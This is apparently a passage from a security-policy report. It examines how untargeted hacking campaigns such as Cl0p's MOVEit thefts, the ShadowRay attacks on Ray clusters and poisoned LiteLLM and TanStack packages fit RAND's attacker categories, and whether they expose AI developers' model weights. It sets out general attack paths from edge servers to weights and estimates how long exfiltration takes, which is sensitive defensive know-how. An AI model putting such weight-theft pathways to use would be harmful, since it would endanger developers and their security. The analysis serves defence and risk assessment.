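| Individual zero-days, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A score is the chance that one operation succeeds against one arbitrary target, assumed to be an average technology company with protection equivalent to SL1. Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) in 20-point bands. On these estimates, an operation that tries to use a zero-day will probably fail at OC2 and succeed at OC3.

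"Zero-days at scale" refers to attackers who have many zero-days, not to those who use one zero-day on many victims. RAND's main examples are states that learn of flaws before the public does, such as China, which requires people who discover flaws to report them to the government. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has 50 and can therefore break through several layers of defence in turn. Cl0p used one zero-day against MOVEit, so that campaign belongs in the row for individual zero-days.

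The scores are expert judgements, and RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the higher categories, and their opinions on zero-days at scale varied particularly widely. The scores date from 2024, when RAND put an asterisk beside methods it thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering and attacks on AI software, but not beside any of the four rows on software flaws. Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to help develop a zero-day exploit, so the OC2 score of 2 for individual zero-days may now be too low.

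Even accurate scores would be a poor guide to a developer's risk from an untargeted campaign, because they are for an attacker who wants to get into one company and looks for a way in. Cl0p already had a way into MOVEit servers and looked for companies running them. By the rough estimate given earlier, it broke into about a fifth of the MOVEit servers that were online, which would put the chance for a company running MOVEit near the boundary between a score of 1 and 2. Most companies didn't run MOVEit, so the chance that Cl0p would break directly into an average company was far lower, even though the campaign was almost certain to hit somebody.

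RAND points out that at least one success becomes more likely as the number of operations grows. If each of five independent OC2 operations has a 20 to 40% chance against the same company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 to 92%. A developer that has to withstand years of attacks therefore can't rely much on a single attempt being unlikely to succeed.

The scores also count an attack as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal model weights, even if further steps are still necessary. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count, and presumably neither would stealing staff records from a payroll company. This may explain why attacks through vendors score only 2 in OC3, even though 84% of known MOVEit victims lost data through a third party. Such attacks are an easy way to obtain personal data, but few vendors have access that would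 help an attacker reach the weights.

### Which category MOVEit belongs in

The MOVEit campaign falls into a different category depending on which part of RAND's description one applies.

| Criterion | What is known about the campaign | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of victims | Anyone running the product | OC2 |
| Skill | A zero-day, an automated attack and a web shell written for MOVEit | OC3 |
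| Length of the mass theft before the patch | Four days | OC1 |
| Time from the first known test to the theft | 22 months | OC5 |
| Money per affected organisation, if the campaign cost $1 million | About $370 | OC1 |
| Money per direct victim, if the campaign cost $1 million | About $2,300 | OC2 |

The choice of victims points to OC2, because this was an untargeted attack by a capable group, Cl0p. But Cl0p's skill points to OC3, which RAND says includes "many world-renowned criminal hacker groups". The scores for individual zero-days also point to OC3, since RAND thinks an OC3 operation is much more likely than an OC2 operation to succeed with one.

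Calendar time is nearly useless as a criterion here, and RAND's time limits make more sense as a measure of work. Twenty-two months is longer than the year RAND allows for OC4, but Cl0p clearly doesn't belong with the top-priority operations of a major state. The known tests were brief, and the group may have done nothing with the exploit for most of the period.

Nobody outside the group knows what the campaign cost. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so even the cheapest would use up the whole OC2 budget, and the most expensive would exceed the OC3 budget. Cl0p may have found the flaw itself and spent only its own people's time on it. If it bought the exploit at a price like the one reported for the Accellion exploit, the whole campaign would fall in OC3.

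Dividing the cost among the victims puts the campaign in a lower tier. OC3's $1 million budget, spread over about 2,700 affected organisations, comes to about $370 each, well below the OC1 limit of $1,000. RAND does not make this calculation. Most of those organisations, however, lost data through a vendor that Cl0p had attacked. Dividing by only the 430 or so direct victims gives about $2,300 each, which is within OC2. A $1 million campaign falls to the OC2 limit at 100 victims and to the OC1 limit at 1,000.

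The same thing happens with labour. Suppose ten people worked for six months, about 1,260 working days in total. That is less than half a day for each affected organisation and about three days for each direct victim, both within the several days of work RAND allows in OC1. Dividing the labour this way makes a group's operation look more amateurish the more organisations it breaks into.

### What counts as one operation

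These results depend on what RAND means by an operation. Its budgets are for "the specific operation", which could mean the whole campaign or the attack on one victim.

Some of RAND's wording suggests that an operation has one victim. It describes outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 as having no existing access to "the organization", and its scores are for a single target. Treating each victim separately would also explain why RAND moves capable groups down to OC2 when their attacks are untargeted, since they spend less on each victim. But if every MOVEit break-in was a separate operation, then hundreds of OC1 or OC2 operations used the same zero-day and, at least among companies that ran MOVEit, almost certainly succeeded far more often than RAND's scores for those categories suggest.

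If we count the whole campaign as the operation, MOVEit is in OC3. That is a more sensible description of what Cl0p did, but RAND's phrase about capable groups and untargeted attacks would then cover little besides campaigns with a low total cost.

RAND would probably reply that a finished exploit counts as existing infrastructure, not as part of an operation's budget. It makes a similar argument about state attackers. An attacker who already has a $500,000 exploit pays much less than that to use it again, so the exploit's price is too high an estimate of the attack's cost. On this view, the cost per victim really is low, but it doesn't indicate how capable the attacker is.

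This reply is persuasive, but accepting it means moving the MOVEit campaign up to OC3. RAND limits an OC2 operation to the personal infrastructure of one skilled individual, while OC3 allows "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure". A zero-day with an automated attack and a purpose-built web shell looks much more like OC3. The categories are also upper limits, so an operation with more than one person's infrastructure exceeds OC2 however little it spends on each victim.

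RAND's one rule for such conflicts, that a category's definition overrides its title, doesn't help here because the resource limits and the sentence about untargeted attacks are both part of the OC2 definition. Cl0p exceeds the limits but matches the sentence. The resource limits are the better guide for a defender. A company running MOVEit in May 2023 faced the same exploit whether or not Cl0p had heard of the company, so it needed protection against OC3 skill.

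The criminal miners who attacked Exchange within three days of the patch are a less clear case, because they may have relied on other attackers' web shells. Hafnium, a state-sponsored group whose operations would normally be in OC4, was using the same flaws, and in late February 2021 it began breaking into Exchange servers indiscriminately. Moving that attack down to OC2 because it was untargeted would make even less sense than doing so for Cl0p, since Hafnium had four zero-days that worked together.

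### Where defences against zero-days begin

RAND used its feasibility scores to help decide which measures each security level should include. A measure against a particular attack goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker category scores above 1 for that attack. Individual zero-days score 1 in OC1 and 2 in OC2, so defences against them should begin at SL2.

RAND's advice on SL3 suggests a later start. It writes that at that level "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities", partly because of zero-days. RAND therefore calls defence in depth a critical requirement, meaning that there must be further barriers behind any that an attacker breaks through. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

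Zero-days at scale show the same one-level gap. They score 2 in OC3, so by the rule defences should begin at SL3, but RAND cites attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days as a reason for the four layers at SL4. In both cases, RAND tells defenders to assume the attack only at the level where its score reaches 4, meaning it would succeed against an average company 60 to 80% of the time.

The rule and the advice don't strictly contradict each other. RAND says the scores informed its benchmarks, but that it settled the benchmarks through repeated consultation with experts, not by formula. Some SL2 measures also limit the damage from a zero-day without assuming that one exists. For example, developers at SL2 keep weights only on servers, not laptops, and require hardware security keys for sensitive work. SL2 is also meant to thwart only most OC2 operations, and an attack that succeeds 20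 to 40% of the time against a company with weaker protection already fails most of the time.

The gap still matters to a developer that stops at SL2, because RAND's definition of that level covers "nontargeted attacks" and the developer could easily conclude that it covers Cl0p. Cl0p's MOVEit campaign fit SL2 in its targeting, but it used a zero-day, which RAND tells defenders to assume at SL3. For a developer that wants to prepare for such campaigns, RAND's scheme therefore points to SL3, though SL3 might not stop them.

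### How developers and regulators describe the attackers

When RAND wrote its report, several developers had published policies that tied a model's security to its capabilities. RAND cites two from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. RAND observed that the levels in such policies often depended on which attackers a model should be secure against, but that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It designed its own levels to fill that gap.

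The October 2024 version of Anthropic's earlier ASL-3 standard dealt with targeting more explicitly than RAND does. It covered criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime, whether or not they targeted Anthropic, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques without novel attack chains. It excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build novel attack chains with zero-days.

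Cl0p most naturally falls within that standard as an organised criminal group. It has repeatedly used zero-days, but there is no public evidence that it has a state's resources or backing. Hafnium's attacks on Exchange are harder to place. They were broad and untargeted, which would bring them within the standard, but their use of a new chain of zero-days would seem to exclude them. Anthropic's wording therefore allows for indiscriminate attacks by states, but it is unclear how it applies when a state uses its best tools in such an attack.

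Other documents from 2025 say less about targeting. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with particular RAND security levels, so it inherits RAND's treatment of untargeted attacks and the uncertainty about where MOVEit belongs. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework mainly lists the security controls it expects for highly capable models and does not grade attackers as RAND does. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to state which attackers their security should protect against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Cl0p is clearly a non-state outsider, but the category also includes Black Kingdom, and a developer could prepare for one without being ready for the other.

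In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It reproduced the five categories unchanged, including the sentences that put untargeted attacks in OC1 and OC2. To sort notes from its expert workshop and interviews, it used shorter labels, with "professional, opportunistic attacks" for OC2 and "targeted attacks, persistent actors" for OC3. These labels were only examples to help with coding, but they make targeting the dividing line between the two categories. By that standard, MOVEit would fall below OC3 despite its zero-day.

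The newer report keeps individual zero-days but doesn't list zero-days at scale as a separate method. It is also more pessimistic about some methods that attackers can use on many organisations at once. In 2024, RAND gave OC1 operations a score of 1 for attacks through outside code that a developer builds into its own software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through the software supply chain scored highly at every level, including OC1, because so much AI development depends on open-source components that are easy to tamper with. The two sets of scores concern different assets and come from different experts, so the difference between them doesn't measure any improvement in attackers' abilities.

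The 2026 report also lets a developer choose different levels for different assets. Its example is an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its research techniques at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This is reasonable against an attacker who chooses what to steal, but an untargeted campaign hits whatever systems run the vulnerable product, and the documents, messages and code that contain research techniques are spread across many more systems than the weights.

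## What an untargeted campaign can reach inside an AI developer

Campaigns that were not aimed at AI companies have hit several of them, including OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The companies confirmed that attackers took personal records and credentials, and criminals claim to have also taken source code. Criminals have also broken into machine-learning servers that held trained models, but they mostly used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. No one has confirmed that attackers copied a model's weights in any of these incidents.

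### What a developer holds

Staff and customer records are usually the easiest of a developer's assets to reach, because companies send them to payroll firms, insurers and other outsiders. Internal documents and research ideas are mostly in email, chat and shared folders. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, some research ideas fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so one stolen mailbox could expose them.

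Developers' laptops and code repositories often contain source code and credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let people and programs into other systems. Machine-learning servers train models and run them for users. Many companies manage these servers with Ray, a free framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. The models' weights are files on these servers and in the storage they use.

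| Asset | Widely used products that touch it | What untargeted campaigns have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and customer records | MOVEit, Oracle E-Business Suite | Attackers copied records from thousands of organisations, including the AI company Nuance |
| Internal documents and research ideas | Exchange, Slack | The Lemon Duck miners took over Exchange mailboxes, and thieves may have obtained AI developers' project details from a vendor |
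| Credentials and source code | GitHub, free software packages, the LiteLLM gateway | Attackers took credentials from OpenAI's code repositories |
| Machine-learning servers | Ray | Criminals ran their own programs on hundreds of clusters |
| Model weights | Ray, Hugging Face, cloud storage | Weights were within reach on some Ray servers, but there is no confirmed theft |

This order is typical, but a company can easily change it. If it leaves a machine-learning server open to the internet, an outsider may get to its models more easily than to its payroll files. Fortune learned that Anthropic's Mythos model existed because the company had left details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

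### AI companies hit through a single flaw

Nuance Communications, a healthcare AI company that Microsoft owns, used MOVEit to exchange files with customers and business partners. In an account that its client Adventist Health posted as *Notice of Progress Software Security Incident*, Nuance dated the theft to 28 and 29 May 2023, before Progress had disclosed the flaw in MOVEit. The stolen files included names, dates of birth, diagnoses, medication records and imaging reports, but not the images. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the breach affected 13 healthcare clients and 1.2 million patients.

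Nuance said that the attackers got no further than the MOVEit application. The case fits the strict definition of mass exploitation, but it had little to do with AI, since any other contractor with hospital records on a MOVEit server could have lost the same files. An AI developer with a similar server would probably lose staff or customer records, but it could lose model weights only if it had carelessly stored them there.

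The attacks on Ray gave intruders much deeper access. Ray accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could connect to its dashboard, so an outsider could run programs on the cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this a feature. It tells users in its documentation to run Ray only inside a protected network, but many left the dashboard open to the internet.

The Ray flaw falls between a zero-day and an n-day. Researchers made it public in late 2023, but two years later Anyscale had still not patched it directly, so owners had to protect themselves by restricting who could connect.

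MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found hundreds of compromised clusters at medical and video analytics companies, universities and other organisations. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and copied files of scrambled passwords. The servers also held credentials for databases, cloud accounts, Slack, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models.

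In November 2025 the same company found another campaign, by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports over 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. But at least one real victim had a cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

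The attackers stole credentials that gave them full control of one victim's production database. Some of the machines they broke into also held the weights of the victims' own models. One server had a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because that would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Even if it were much smaller, the archive held a large part of a company's work, and the attackers could have copied it.

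Oligo says the attackers could steal models, but doesn't show that they did or name the victims. Anyscale lists OpenAI, Amazon and Uber among Ray's users, but using Ray doesn't make a company vulnerable if outsiders can't reach its Ray dashboard. The campaigns are strong evidence that untargeted attackers can reach a company's models, but much weaker evidence that they could do so at a leading developer.

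LiteLLM, a free gateway that passes requests to language models from many providers and manages the keys for them, could give attackers access to AI companies in a similar way. In 2026 an attacker exploited an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026). As with the MOVEit flaw, attackers could exploit it without logging in. Sysdig, a security company that recorded the attack, thought the attacker needed only the public advisory and LiteLLM's published database design.

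Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA later confirmed attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw. It is not clear how many organisations lost keys through either flaw, or whether any were AI developers. A developer that mainly uses its own models presumably needs LiteLLM less than its vendors do.

### Poisoned packages and stolen credentials

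Most software includes packages, pieces of code that other people publish for anyone to use. Companies download them from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of the package, which users may install automatically.

Attacks that use poisoned software packages are untargeted when they hit whoever installs the package, but like the SolarWinds attack, they are not mass exploitation in the strict sense. A poisoned package may give an attacker a starting point deeper inside a company than an attack on its mail server would, because it runs on developers' laptops and on the machines that build the company's software.

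In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM. According to TechInformed, two malicious versions appeared on 24 March after someone compromised a maintainer's account. LiteLLM's developers thought the attack had probably started with Trivy, a security scanner they used when building the software. TeamPCP had also compromised Trivy, and the group's malware collected cloud keys and GitHub tokens, according to Help Net Security.

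Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was one of the companies affected. In its first statement, it said it was one of thousands (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The attack began with a security scanner and spread to Mercor through a free package. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers.

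It is still unclear how much the thieves learned about those developers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Wired reported that the thieves might have obtained training methods. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated.

In conclusions published on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The Next Web reported a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1% of the experts, so the two accounts are compatible.

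Mercor also said the impact on customer information was very limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms. It added that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it over the preceding months. This suggests that the labs did not consider the loss disastrous, although they also need the training data and Mercor has an interest in reassuring them.

OpenAI has disclosed two incidents. The first involved Axios, an npm package. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers hijacked a maintainer's account and published two versions containing a backdoor. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps then downloaded and ran one of these versions. Signing lets a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the company's signing certificate could make a fake app look genuine.

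*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that attackers accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. OpenAI replaced its signing certificate as a precaution. Google attributes the Axios attack to a North Korean group, so it wasn't a criminal campaign, but a criminal with the same access to the package could have reached the same signing process.

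In May, attackers poisoned TanStack, a collection of packages for building web interfaces, as part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers used the devices to take a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories, which also contained signing certificates. OpenAI said the attackers took no other information or code, and it found no later access and no misuse of the credentials.

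After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing controls that make computers wait before installing newly published packages. The TanStack attack came within five weeks of the company's first statement, before the rollout was finished. The controls would have stopped the malicious download, but they had not yet reached the two devices.

The same campaign hit Mistral AI. According to its *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), a worm (a program that spreads by itself) published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call Mistral's models. These versions were online for about three hours. The npm versions didn't work because a file was missing, but the PyPI version tried to steal credentials from anyone who used it on a Linux machine. Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure.

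A seller using the TeamPCP name then offered what they said were 450 Mistral code repositories, about 5 gigabytes, for no more than $25,000. The seller described the files as code for training, testing and running models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that attackers had compromised a system it used to manage code, but said they had not reached its core repositories or research environments. No public evidence had confirmed that the files were genuine when Hackread published *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

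Mistral's statement and the seller's offer could both be accurate if the seller had real but peripheral code. The low asking price fits that explanation, though criminals don't always know what stolen research is worth.

### From an edge server to the weights

An edge server is an internet-facing machine at the boundary of a company's network, such as a mail or file transfer server. To steal the model weights, a criminal who breaks into one at an AI developer still has to notice whose server it is, find credentials for other systems, get to the machines that hold the weights, and copy out very large files without anyone stopping him.

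Whether an attacker notices who the victim is depends largely on how he makes money. The later Ray attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, so they automatically checked each machine's processors and whether they had full control of it. They looked for Nvidia's A100 chips in particular. They also checked whether a machine was in China, but only to choose a download site that would work there. There is little sign that they cared who their victims were, though they could have learned a great deal about them.

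An extortion group would almost certainly notice that it had broken into a famous AI developer, because it has to know a victim's name to demand money. Cl0p recorded which organisations it could reach before it stole their files, and the seller of the alleged Mistral code advertised it under the company's name. But the group might not notice until after the flaw is fixed, since Cl0p has needed weeks to sort its stolen files and owners may fix the flaw within days.

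The evidence that untargeted attackers can find credentials is much stronger. The Ray attackers found them in programs' settings and configuration files, and TeamPCP designed its LiteLLM malware to collect them automatically. OpenAI confirmed a theft of this kind. A Hugging Face token could be especially useful to an attacker because it may give access to a private collection of models without any further break-in.

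A stolen credential is useful to an attacker only if it still works and gives access to something valuable. OpenAI replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, but a company that didn't notice the theft might leave its credentials valid for months. Attackers also have more difficulty moving deeper into a network if each credential gives access to only a small part of it.

None of the named AI companies has reported that an untargeted campaign reached the machines that held its weights. Nuance says its intruders stayed within MOVEit, and OpenAI and Mistral say theirs got no further than employee devices and code systems. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are fairly credible because the companies described specific losses, and OpenAI also hired outside investigators. Still, a company can only find access that its records captured, so finding no evidence of further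 access does not prove there was none.

Attackers who broke into Ray servers often didn't need to move to another system, because the models were already there. If a cluster had many machines, the attackers could spread to the others by submitting jobs through Ray, as a legitimate user would. Developers also need copies of the weights on the machines that run their models, so a flaw in machine-learning software is more dangerous to them than a flaw in a payroll system.

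The weights are also much larger than the files that extortionists usually steal. A model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers would occupy 2 terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The 240-gigabyte archive on the Ray server would take about half an hour, and 5 gigabytes of source code would take 40 seconds.

The Ray attackers had enough time to copy models. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw them keep remote control of one machine for 22 hours, which is long enough to copy about 10 terabytes at the same speed. It is less clear whether they could have done so unnoticed. They hid their mining by using only about 60% of a machine's processing power and giving their programs innocent names, but a transfer of several terabytes is harder to disguise. Half a model's weights are also generally of little use, whereas an extortionist can threaten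 a victim with whatever files he copied before he was interrupted.

The largest theft claimed in these incidents was from Mercor. Particle.news' *Mercor Confirms Impact From LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack as Extortion Claims Mount*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and personal records. Nobody had verified the claim. If it is true, an untargeted attack led to the theft of as much data as a very large model contains, but from a vendor's systems, which are presumably less well guarded than a developer's weights.

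An intruder's chance of stealing the weights is the product of his chances at each step. Suppose an intruder on an edge server has a 50% chance of recognizing the victim, a 50% chance of finding useful credentials, a 5% chance of then reaching the weights and a 20% chance of copying them all out. He would succeed about once in 400 break-ins. If he broke directly into a machine that holds the weights, he would skip the second and third steps and succeed once in ten. These invented numbers illustrate why the system he enters first can matter more than how many companies he breaks into.

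### When an untargeted breach becomes a targeted one

An attacker who breaks into many organizations can still pick out a few to pursue afterwards, as the SolarWinds attackers did. A spy who found an AI developer among thousands of victims would probably pursue it. The Ray attackers also sorted their victims, but by hardware, so a wealthy developer's cluster would have attracted them mainly as a place to mine cryptocurrency.

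The original attackers may also pass their access to someone with other plans. Help Net Security reports that Google found credentials stolen by TeamPCP were later used in partnerships with ransomware groups. TeamPCP poisoned LiteLLM, but Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its leak site. If the listing was genuine, either the access or the stolen data had probably been passed on. CISA has described the group behind Cl0p as both a broker and a buyer of access, so this trade is not new to mass exploitation.

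Resale makes an untargeted break-in more dangerous because the original attacker no longer has to recognise what he has found or know how to exploit it. A cryptocurrency miner who breaks into an AI company may have no use for its research, but he can sell his access to someone who does. The buyer then starts inside the network, with time to study one victim. He still has to reach the model weights, and he may lose his access if the company has found the original break-in.

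A state could be one of the buyers. If the US allegations about Hafnium's contractors are true, China has already benefited from indiscriminate break-ins that it may not have ordered. However, some of these contractors allegedly also took instructions from intelligence officers, which would set them apart from ordinary criminals.

On Exchange servers, criminals may have taken over web shells left by spies. Spies could also take over a criminal's web shell if they found it and got past any password on it. Investigators would struggle to recognise this, because an intelligence agency using a criminal's stolen password looks much like any other intruder using it.

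The clearest example at an AI developer involves a handful of people in a private Discord chat, rather than a state or a ransomware gang. In April 2026 they got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. One member of the chat worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group combined this person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to work out where the model was.

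The poisoned LiteLLM package was not aimed at Anthropic, but within a month information from one victim, Mercor, had helped people who were looking for an Anthropic model. Mercor could be right that the breach affected very little customer information, since a few details about Anthropic's past practices were apparently enough to locate the model. The contractor's credentials were probably more important, because knowing where the model was would not have helped much without a way to log in.

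The group could use Mythos but didn't obtain its weights. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also told Fortune that China must already have breached the model if "some random Discord online forum" could, but this was a guess, and he offered no direct evidence for it. His point about the number of users is stronger, since each contractor or partner with a login gives an attacker another account to steal. Developers can let outsiders use a model without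 giving them the weights, so a stolen account is much more likely to give an attacker use of the model than its weights.

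## Whether preparing for a higher tier protects against untargeted campaigns

Preparing for a stronger attacker can make a developer's weights much harder to steal, but it can't keep untargeted campaigns out of every server that the developer and its vendors run. The claim that such campaigns expose AI developers whatever tier they have prepared for treats these as one problem. Set out step by step, the argument is:

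1. Untargeted campaigns select victims by the product they run.
2. Some of these campaigns use zero-days, so prompt patching cannot prevent the first breach.
3. AI developers or their vendors run products of the kind that these campaigns exploit.
4. So attackers can break in somewhere, whatever tier the developer has prepared for.
5. A breach somewhere leads to the asset that the tier is meant to protect.
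6. So that asset is exposed, whatever the tier.

The argument draws one conclusion about break-ins of any kind and another about the model's weights, which are the protected asset in RAND's scheme. The evidence for the first is good, but the second needs much more evidence, because an intruder on a mail server is usually still far from reaching the weights.

### Whether attackers can get in somewhere

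Cl0p's victims had little in common except MOVEit, which fits the claim that untargeted campaigns select by product. There is no sign that Cl0p skipped anyone for being well defended, although choosing a product already narrows the field and Cl0p had a partial list of names before it stole anything. The argument depends only on attackers ignoring a developer's security level when they choose victims, and in these campaigns they apparently did.

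Responding quickly helps little against a zero-day, as the attack on the Canadian province of Nova Scotia shows. According to the Government of Nova Scotia's *The Cyber Security Attack on Nova Scotia's MOVEit System* (2024), an employee read about the flaw in industry news on 1 June 2023, the day after Progress announced it. The province took its server offline, installed the patch and restored the service by the end of the day. Attackers had already copied 5,860 files on 30 and 31 May.

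However, many campaigns use n-days, and a higher level does help against those. RAND's example deadlines for installing updates get shorter as the level rises.

| Level | Staff devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month, if updating is difficult or risky |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3 | 2 days for critical updates | 7 days for critical updates |

Black Kingdom's main wave of attacks on Exchange began 16 days after the patch. A company that met the SL3 deadline would have patched in time, but one that used all 21 days allowed at SL2 might not have. Even the SL3 deadline was too long to guarantee protection from the first miners, who arrived within three days.

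It is harder to establish that leading AI developers run these products, since they don't publish lists of the software they use. Nuance ran MOVEit, but it is a healthcare company, not a developer of frontier models. A young company that keeps most of its work in hosted services may have no file transfer server or Exchange server. Its payroll firm or insurer might run one, though, and the developer might never know. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that thousands of organisations hit through MOVEit had no way of knowing that their information passed through it.

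### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose a developer depends on k exposed products, and each has a chance h of mass exploitation in a given year. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − h)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − h)^k

If h is 2%, the chance of at least one hit in a year is about 10% for five products and 33% for 20. Over five years, those chances rise to about 40% and 87%.

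The 2% is invented, but it is plausible for file transfer software. Between late 2020 and late 2026, Cl0p ran large campaigns against the file transfer products of four vendors: Accellion, Fortra, Progress and Cleo. If about 20 vendors sell comparable products, that is four campaigns in 120 vendor-years, or roughly 3% a year. Most other business software probably has a lower rate, because criminals give file transfer products special attention. David, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2023) thought it very likely that skilled hackers were studying every leading file transfer product, in *MOVEit SQLi Zero-Day (CVE-2023-34362) Exploited by CL0P Ransomware Group*, an analysis by the internet company Akamai.

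The formula assumes that hits on different products are independent. If all 20 products contained the same component and could fail only through it, attackers would exploit all of them or none, and the chance of at least one hit would be 2%. If hits never fell in the same year, perhaps because a single group was responsible and could run only one campaign at a time, the chance would be 40%. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure near the top of the possible range. Shared components would lower the chance of any hit, but would make years with a hit worse because several products would fail together.

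An attack on a product also doesn't necessarily breach every company that runs it. Cl0p broke into about a fifth of the MOVEit servers that were online, by the rough estimate earlier. If attackers breach a fifth of a product's users each time, a company's yearly chance of a breach falls to about 2% with five products and 8% with 20.

Including vendors pushes the chance of a hit back up. A developer with five exposed products of its own and ten vendors that each run five different ones depends on 55 products, which gives a 67% chance of at least one hit a year. That estimate is too high for most companies, since vendors often run the same software and many hold nothing of the developer's worth stealing. Still, a developer that counts only its own servers may miss most of the products it depends on.

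The tier that a developer has prepared for does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if the preparation reduces k or changes what lies behind each product. RAND's SL3 should reduce k, because its main theme is reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit. A developer at SL3 keeps an inventory of all its software and removes whatever it can't manage properly. Putting a server behind a login that outsiders must pass first has much the same effect as removing it. If these measures took a developer from 20 exposed products to five, its chance of a hit would drop from 33% to 10%.

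Attackers can therefore get in somewhere whatever tier a developer prepares for, but it doesn't follow that they are equally likely to do so at every tier. The first claim is modest, since few security teams would say that none of their servers, or their vendors' servers, could ever be compromised through a zero-day.

### Which defences held

The MOVEit and Exchange campaigns offer some evidence about which defences work against attackers who choose victims by the software they use. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or from victims describing their own response, so it should be read with some caution.

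Owners of MOVEit servers patched unusually fast. The security ratings company Bitsight found that at least 77% of the organisations vulnerable on 31 May were no longer vulnerable by 12 July (Umbelino and Stone, 2023, *New research reveals rapid remediation of MOVEit Transfer vulnerabilities*). Organisations typically fix flaws at about 5% a month, and at that rate the same progress would take 29 months. The patching came too late to stop Cl0p, but it left fewer vulnerable servers for imitators to attack.

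Request filtering is the only defence that may have stopped the MOVEit exploit before a patch existed. A web application firewall inspects web requests and blocks those that look like attacks. David and colleagues report that Akamai's firewall blocked an attempt against a financial company on 27 May, the first day of the mass theft. This is plausible, because SQL injection is an old attack and a filter can recognise its general form without knowing the particular flaw. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, and its only example is one unnamed customer. To judge how well filters work, we would also need to know how many of Cl0p's victims had one.

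Microsoft released a one-click tool for Exchange that mitigated one of the flaws on servers whose owners couldn't patch immediately, and later built the same protection into its antivirus software. This helped against the criminals who came later, but it was too late for anyone whose mail Hafnium had stolen in January.

Cutting a file transfer server off from the internet stops outsiders from exploiting it, but also makes it of little use. When Progress announced further MOVEit flaws in mid-June, the Government of Nova Scotia briefly blocked outside access to its server, installed the patches and lost no more files. But Umbelino and Stone cite reports that nobody had exploited the June flaws in any attack, so the province might have lost none anyway.

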